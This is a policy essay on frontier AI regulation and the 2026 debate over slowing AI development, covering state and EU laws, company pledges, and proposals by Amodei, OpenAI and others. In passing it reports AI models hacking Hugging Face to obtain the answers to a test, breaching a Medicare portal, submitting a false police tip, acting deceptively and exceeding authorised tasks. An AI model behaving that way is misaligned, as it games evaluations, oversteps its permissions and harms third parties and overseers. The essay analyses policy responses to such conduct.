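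Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, adds a yearly audit. Large developers must hire an independent auditor with experience in frontier-model safety and give that auditor unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to judge the framework's quality. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, so it has less information than the auditor.

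The audits start in 2028, which could be late. If the time horizon METR measures for AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in the 18 months between the governor signing the law and the audit duty taking effect. Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated before the audits start.

The states also update their laws slowly. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Bengio reported, after two to six years developers will need only a tenth of the computing power to train an equally capable model, so models as capable as those the 10²⁶ threshold covers today will increasingly fall below it.

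### Federal orders and the threat to state law

Federal policy on frontier models is mostly voluntary, so it is not regulation in the sense used here. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government early access to their models. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The access can last up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks on the models (Ropes & Gray, 2026). This arrangement may help the government and its partners fix software before attackers use a new model against it, but outside researchers cannot learn much from classified tests.

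One part of the order does rest on binding law. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report that the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing computer-crime statutes against people who use AI to break into systems.

An earlier order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI rules in court (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. A bipartisan House draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten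 Rules* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections, though a federal standard could follow.

If a federal override replaced the state laws with equivalent duties, companies would save some paperwork and researchers would lose nothing. But an override that suspended the laws without replacing them would remove the main American disclosure duties for three years. The timing would matter most, because many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in that period.

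| Law | What it takes from research | What it gives back | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | State-of-the-art evaluations; attacks on safeguards | Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Commission can move the threshold; code reviewed at least every two years |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Companies' own thresholds and assessments; industry best practice | Public report on each model; yearly incident summary | Yearly advice to the legislature |
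| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Public reports; incident reports in 72 hours | Amendment by the legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, main duties 2028) | The same, plus auditors who understand model safety | Audit summaries; machine-readable risk summaries | Yearly advice to the legislature from 2029 |
| Federal order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Classified benchmarks | Early access for the government and its partners | The president can revise or revoke it |

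### Principles first, rules later

Regulation can set principles, which state a goal such as keeping the risk of catastrophe low, or rules, which prescribe an action such as running a named test on every model above a certain size. Rules are easier to check and clearer for companies, but they are useful only if somebody knows which actions work.

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and other researchers argued in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that frontier AI regulation should start mostly with principles under close supervision, and become more specific as safety practices mature and the regulator gains expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. American drug law also became more specific over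 time. Congress required only "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and the FDA spent eight years working out what that meant.

The FDA could do this because it could reject a company's evidence. California adopted the flexible part of the approach without that supervision, since no agency approves the frameworks or can send a weak one back. The EU is closer to what Schuett et al. proposed, because the AI Office can find a developer's measures inadequate and order better ones.

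Some rules can be specific from the start. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports does not depend on how a model works, and neither does a ban on auditors with a financial interest in the company. Regulators should wait to name a safety test in a rule until independent teams get the same results from the test and it reliably finds flaws that researchers have planted. If AI progresses slowly, regulators can follow the FDA's example and let such rules accumulate. If it progresses quickly, they will not have eight years to do this, and guidance that expires after a year or so is better than a permanent regulation.

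### Public bodies that do research and oversight

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million and no legal power over companies. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It tests models and publishes Inspect, free software that other researchers use to run evaluations. It also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million, offering up to £1 million per project.

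Developers may show more to an institute that can't fine them, just as pilots report safety problems to NASA, which can't penalize them. Anthropic and OpenAI let UK AISI read the full reasoning text of their models. But AISI has no legal power to compel access, so other companies can refuse.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests models by agreement with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and Congress had allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and that the company fixed them within one business day. No law required the test or the repair. Fixing a security flaw takes little time and pleases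 customers, so we can't infer from this case what a company would do if a finding meant delaying a product by six months.

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but its evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough investigation took six of them three months, about as long as UK AISI needed to publish its analysis of Mythos 5, the whole unit could complete 24 a year, provided it did nothing else. In 2025 the office also put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical work on AI safety, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser.

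The Act also lets a panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead the Commission to evaluate it. None of the American laws has a similar mechanism. Such alerts would be useful when progress is fast, because an outside researcher who finds a dangerous capability would not have to wait for the next annual report.

### Who should do what

The next table compares the current division of work with one that fits the evidence better.

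| Job | Who does it now | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Mostly the developer, in its framework | Legislators, with a regulator setting the details |
| Design safety methods | Developers, universities and nonprofits | The same people, with more public money for slow or unprofitable work |
| Measure capabilities and risks | Developers, with outsiders by invitation | Developers, plus public institutes with a right of access and tests of their own |
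| Check the developer's account | EU AI Office; paid auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Auditors whom the regulator assigns |
| Enforce | EU AI Office; state attorneys general | The same bodies, kept apart from whoever collects reports of near misses |
| Pay | Developers for their own tests and audits; taxpayers for institutes | Large developers through a levy that the government spends |

The first row needs the biggest change. Researchers may one day be able to estimate that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, but they have no special expertise in whether the public should accept that risk. Developers are poorly placed to decide because they receive much of the benefit and bear little of the harm. Current frameworks still leave the decision to developers, largely because legislators would struggle to set a numerical limit that anyone could check.

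Legislators can take over part of the decision without setting a number. For example, they could forbid a company from using a model for unsupervised research until an outside assessor has examined it. Researchers would still choose the assessment methods and could change them every few months.

Illinois's emergency management agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. A larger levy could also pay for evaluations and research on how to improve them. Companies would then be financing their own regulator, as drug companies partly do, so the government should set the levy by law and keep the companies out of decisions about how to spend it.

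### Whether the laws have changed what companies do

The laws have made disclosure more formal. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and other large developers did the same. But SB 53's preamble says that the major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly made existing documents more uniform and made it illegal to break them.

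That second change has had some effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, so it had complied. Before the law, this dispute would have been about the company's good faith, but now a court might have to decide what the framework's wording means. OpenAI wrote the framework, though, and can make that wording clearer or weaker as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

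There is much less evidence about how the laws affect research. Dugoua's study of the Montreal Protocol had a comparison group, but almost every frontier developer falls under both the EU and the California rules, so there is no similar group of unregulated companies. Developers also faced a series of embarrassing incidents in the same months, which would have pushed them towards more safety work even without a law. Answers to the Commission's question about how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their practices could provide the first direct evidence, though companies will have reason to credit themselves with changes.

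Legislators could make the effect easier to measure by requiring developers to report how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety research. Anyone could then see whether those figures changed when a new duty took effect. None of the three state laws requires such reports.

### Time taken from research

The people who can explain a model's risks to a regulator are often the ones who would otherwise be working to reduce those risks. Companies complain about this, and so do some researchers who favour regulation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites the requirement that large developers send California a summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even if nothing has changed. The foundation fears that such reports could bury the important information.

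A rough calculation shows how much a law would have to achieve to justify the time researchers spend complying with it. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of finding a working safety method and developers have a 50% chance of using it, which makes the chance of safety 30%. If compliance cuts the researchers' chance by a twentieth, to 57%, the law breaks even by raising the chance of use to about 53%. A useful law should easily do that, but one that only produces documents would slightly reduce the chance of safety.

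A careful developer would do much of the required work anyway. Under SB 53, a company can use its existing model documentation as its transparency report and propose another reasonable schedule for the quarterly summaries. Because the three states copied one template, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments. The audits put more strain on the supply of safety researchers. Latham & Watkins warn that few people will qualify as auditors, since financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and safety researchers rarely have audit experience. Until universities and companies train more people, every researcher who becomes an auditor leaves a research job.

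### Influence of the largest companies

Large companies can influence a law before it passes and an agency afterwards. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. They also narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that cause actual harm, which helps explain why the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face ten months later.

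The lower penalty makes a large difference to enforcement. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $1 million, while the EU could fine the same company $300 million.

Hiring can also be a source of influence. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California agency that receives the incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But the field is small, so regulators, their advisers and the companies will keep hiring from one another, and people may hesitate to offend a future employer.

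The state laws exempt frontier developers below a $500 million revenue threshold from the framework and audit requirements, though these developers still have to publish basic information and report incidents. For these laws, the exemption largely answers another version of the objection, that large companies welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals.

Without regulation, the companies would keep their influence, because they would set every safety standard themselves. It makes more sense to choose duties that are hard to weaken without anyone noticing. Public reports let outsiders see when a framework gets vaguer, and whistleblower protection gives the state a source of information that the company does not control. Illinois could improve its audits by assigning the auditors itself, because a company that selects its own auditor can drop a strict one the following year without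 breaking the rule on payment.

### Regulators' lack of skill

Reuel and colleagues found that few AI experts go into government. California assigned AI incident reports to an agency that mostly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

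How much skill a regulator needs depends on what it has to decide. An agency that checks whether a report arrived within 72 hours needs very little. One that asks a company to explain a strange test result needs a few good scientists, and the AI Office's first questions suggest it has some. An agency that wanted to overrule a developer's claim that a model is safe would need staff as capable as the developer's, access to the model, and the computing power to test it.

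A government can hire such people if it offers interesting work and access to the newest models, as the UK institute has done. The institute also had to learn from its own serious mistake, the Mythos 5 incident. The UK took about two years to build its team, so a government that starts after the first disaster will be short of skilled people when it most needs them, and it may never catch up if takeoff is fast. Until it has a team, it can still put the burden of proof on developers, so that claims the government cannot check do not count in their favour.

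## Company promises and the 2026 campaign to slow the frontier

The laws in force mostly leave companies to decide how safe a model must be, so a great deal depends on what companies do voluntarily. In 2026, safety research changed several of their decisions but failed to prevent a series of embarrassing incidents. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking Congress for binding rules.

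### Decisions that safety research changed

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. This is the clearest case of an alignment evaluation stopping a finished product, and no law required OpenAI to act on the result.

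The decision was probably a small sacrifice for OpenAI, which was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is also unclear how strict the standard was, since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs in UK AISI's simulations. And shelving a release keeps a model from customers but does not stop the company from using it for its own research.

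Both companies also host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI made the agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

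Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a theory of why companies copy each other in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". OpenAI's agreements fit the theory. But the White House had also urged companies to use outside evaluators by then, so it is unclear which influence mattered more.

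Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. And because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could end it.

Anthropic has also slowed its own development slightly. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable.

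Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the project's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that beats top experts by about four.

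### Where voluntary measures fell short

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what can go wrong when nobody has to act on a warning. OpenAI's models broke in to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If the report is right, better research on the risk would have achieved little, because the executives were ignoring the research they had.

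Governments also learned late about incidents that affected them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

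Neither incident did much damage, but a government that doesn't know about a breach cannot check what the agent copied or warn the people whose records it holds. The two delays may have different causes. A company that hasn't noticed an incident needs better monitoring, which is a research problem, while one that knows and says nothing needs a deadline and a penalty. A reporting law should therefore require companies to report when they found out about an incident as well as when it happened.

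Promises to pause would impose the largest burden. In its safety policy, OpenAI has pledged to stop development at a "critical" tier of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Because OpenAI paused without accepting that its pledge applied, outsiders had no standard for judging when it could resume.

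Companies can also rewrite their pledges. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, and told TIME that binding itself alone made little sense while competitors went ahead. Competition explains both changes, and models of AI races predict the same behaviour.

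Companies also have a more sympathetic reason to change their promises. Amodei says that when Anthropic fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list misses some of the largest risks. This is a good reason to let a company update its tests, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide alone whether it still has to stop.

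### Two proposals in June

In June, Amodei argued that governments should now do more than require disclosure. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic had previously supported little beyond disclosure rules. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the serious risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. Transparency was expected to produce the evidence for a better law. Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic revealed in April, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

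He wants rules like those the FAA applies to aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's deployment. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

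This is a demanding job for researchers, because tests for loss of control would have to predict how a model behaves when it does not think anyone is testing it. The experiments on Mythos 5 showed how difficult that is. Evaluations of hacking ability are fairly advanced, so a regulator could block a model for its hacking skills with much more confidence than it could approve one as controllable.

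OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, agrees with Amodei about testing models but not about blocking their release. It proposes turning the main duties in the state laws into a federal law, adding yearly audits, and making CAISI, the federal testing centre, permanent, with more money and staff. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

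The blueprint gives Congress a reason to fund the centre properly, but it also lets a government cancel the evaluations just by underfunding them. Within weeks, the attack on Hugging Face revealed another weakness. OpenAI had proposed that companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the attack involved an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. The periodic outside assessments that OpenAI also proposed would at least cover internal use of such models.

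OpenAI asks researchers to find ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Its blueprint says policymakers have no reliable measure of this and should treat it as urgent. A regulator would need such a measure for any rule that takes effect when AI automates a certain share of AI research.

The two companies disagree most about state law. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, while Amodei wants it mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the blueprint appeared while Washington was looking for a federal approach and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

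Meanwhile, even without a safety law, the federal government was already stopping models. Nolan describes how it used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks in the summer, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It did this with few rules and little explanation. A statute that required published tests and a right of appeal could therefore limit the government's power over AI companies in some ways while making that power more useful.

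### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

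Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures by the following day, including Amodei's and those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. He quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. These shares are small, but many employees do not work on AI research, and a disproportionate number of the signers were senior staff. The letter is better evidence of what the people who build the models fear than of what whole companies think.

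For researchers, the request is mostly about verification. A company that slows down wants to know that its rivals have too, so somebody must be able to check how much computing power goes into capability research without exposing trade secrets. Reuel and colleagues described this kind of technical AI governance in 2024.

The letter's vagueness attracted both signatures and criticism. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models that sometimes break out of a test environment or machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures would help once AI could rapidly improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was right because it let people with very different views support the same preparations.

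### Amodei's case for going slower

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued in September that companies should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated fanatically, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

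His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Developers would accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's simulations, by contrast, starting a pause early is usually best, unless researchers learn much more from later models and much of what they learned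 earlier stops applying. Amodei is in effect claiming that both conditions held in 2023. The first is plausible, since nobody could have studied a swarm of hacking agents then.

Four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly (Mok, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposal within a day, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026).

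### The White House accord

The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator to check it too, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

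The accord covers models during training as well as after release. Most state reporting duties only partly do this. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

All four layers report within the company, so the arrangement relies on directors to act on bad news. That might have helped at OpenAI, if executives there did dismiss warnings that never reached the board. It would not help the Australian government, because the accord gives outsiders no right to hear about an incident. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

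### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei outlined proposed legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

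The fourth principle is a speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and an agency could extend that wait substantially. The fifth principle is pacing. Lifland quotes Amodei's preferred method, which is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

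Amodei's June proposal focused on deployment. By November he wanted oversight to begin when training does, and the summer's incidents are a good argument for the change. But there is no model to test when training starts, so the assessment has to rely on predictions based on earlier models and the amount of computing power. Researchers would also have to define what makes a model "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by releasing its progress in small steps.

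*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions: companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and liability should not replace regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with both.

The next table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it asks of researchers | What it asks of government | What the government could block |
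|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Tests for four severe risks | Mandatory outside testing | Deployment |
| OpenAI, June | Measures of self-improvement; standards for assessment | A stronger CAISI; one federal law in place of state laws | Nothing |
| Employees' letter, July | Tools for managing and checking a slowdown | Support for an international effort | Left open |
| Amodei, September | Checks on training as well as finished models | Help for companies to coordinate; talks with other countries | Left open |
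| White House accord, September | Outside checks on company controls | Nothing binding | Nothing |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments from the start of training; a test that triggers the wait | Licensed testing, waiting periods and capability thresholds | Training, internal use and release |

### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project replied on 1 December that Amodei's plan was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, even though the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements. But he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks the American government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If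 that failed, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

The main disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk and that the right choices can make it "very small". Lifland expects that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, even with help from AI. In Gan's example, a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a one-year deadline if safety research is as productive as assumed. If it is only half as productive, the regulator could not promise both, and an American slowdown alone would not provide enough time.

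The two sides also prefer different tools. Lifland now favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models that lack adequate safety evidence, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than danger. He likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. His group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that beats top experts by three and a half to five months. Gan's results also suggest that the benefit would be modest, because requiring companies to use older models for research removed much less risk than most other ways of using a year's delay.

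Olle Häggström is harsher about the voluntary 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and Häggström calls this total generous because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In fact, a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. Lifland's estimate is four weeks, a third as long.

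Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop on its own, a position its supporters call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it. In Gan's model of a race between three laboratories, one laboratory slowing down alone would make a catastrophe less likely, but by much less than a rule for all three would. The model leaves out the publicity that SURA's supporters also hope for, and what the company would lose by stopping, such as its influence on rivals and its access to the newest models for safety research.

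### Opponents of slowing down

Some people oppose any slowdown. Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed with pacing two days before Amodei's September essay. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown that frightened investors could hurt many households.

There is also a humanitarian argument against delay, which Amodei takes seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, delaying AI means some people will die who could have lived.

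How much patients would lose depends on the measure. A waiting period bars the use of a new model only for work that makes later models more capable. The developer can sell the model and medical researchers can use it immediately, so patients lose only what they would have gained from faster progress on later models. They would lose much more under a full pause. In either case, the loss has to be weighed against the chance of a catastrophe that would also end medical progress.

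Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company could benefit from a rule that stops its rivals from catching up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

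Self-interest is easier to see in a proposal's terms than in its author's position. OpenAI would benefit from replacing state laws with a single federal one and from a testing centre that cannot block its products. Amodei's November outline would let states impose stricter rules on Anthropic, keep the company liable for harm, and let the government stop its training runs. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would find these terms burdensome. But Anthropic has more staff and money for compliance than a new competitor would, and its reputation for caution attracts recruits, so its interests and principles partly overlap.

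Antitrust law is an obstacle because rivals that agree to slow down are agreeing to limit what they produce. They could also use safety meetings to protect their profits. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a public rule do not need a private agreement. They might still need permission to share information about threats and failed safeguards, and Congress could grant that without letting them decide how fast to go.

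### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Chinese developers are close behind. In July, Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026) described one of them, Moonshot AI, as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection also includes a moral claim, which Anthropic shares, that democracies should lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for powerful AI.

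The strength of the objection depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, so a 14-day waiting period that delayed top-expert AI by four weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A delay of three and a half to five months would use up at least 44% of it, and perhaps all of it. A multi-year pause would use up any plausible lead, which is why Lifland wants a deal with China first.

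These figures probably overstate the loss, because Chinese developers have less to copy if American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if the Americans stopped completely, and even the longer delay is less than half of that. Under a fast takeoff, though, a lead of a few months means a much bigger difference in capability, so each month of delay gives up more of the American advantage.

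Amodei replies that the United States can lengthen its lead instead of just using it up. Democracies have far more computing power than China, mainly because of their chip industry and export controls. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls and make chips harder to divert. Better security also helps, because China could gain many months at once by stealing an American model. Anthropic's six-week delay to protect its next model might therefore preserve more of the lead than it gave up.

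The objection also assumes that the winner would control what it built. In the race models, if the leader's unsafe system causes a disaster, everyone is ruined, including the leader. This is a good reason to give up some of the lead for safety, but not to ignore the rival, which might build an unsafe system after the careful country has slowed down.

An agreement with China would remove the problem if both sides could verify compliance. The White House made some progress in September by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to go further by defining their most urgent safety concerns and sharing research. But in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI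 safety* (2026).

Amodei's aim of coordinating with China can conflict with his aim of denying it advanced chips. If the Chinese government sees pacing as a way to keep it behind, it has little reason to sign an agreement, and it has already called the idea a "Cold War tactic". The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for a global risk and proposes a United Nations process on verification. That could make an agreement look less like an American plan, but negotiations among nearly 200 countries would probably be slow. The United States and China have most of the relevant developers and could start by themselves.

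American and Chinese laboratories could test methods for monitoring data centres now, before diplomats negotiate an agreement, so that a government that later wanted one would already have inspection tools. The United States might manage without an agreement if solving alignment takes only another year or two, but if it takes much longer, these tools could matter as much as the alignment research, because without them neither country could safely give researchers the time they need.
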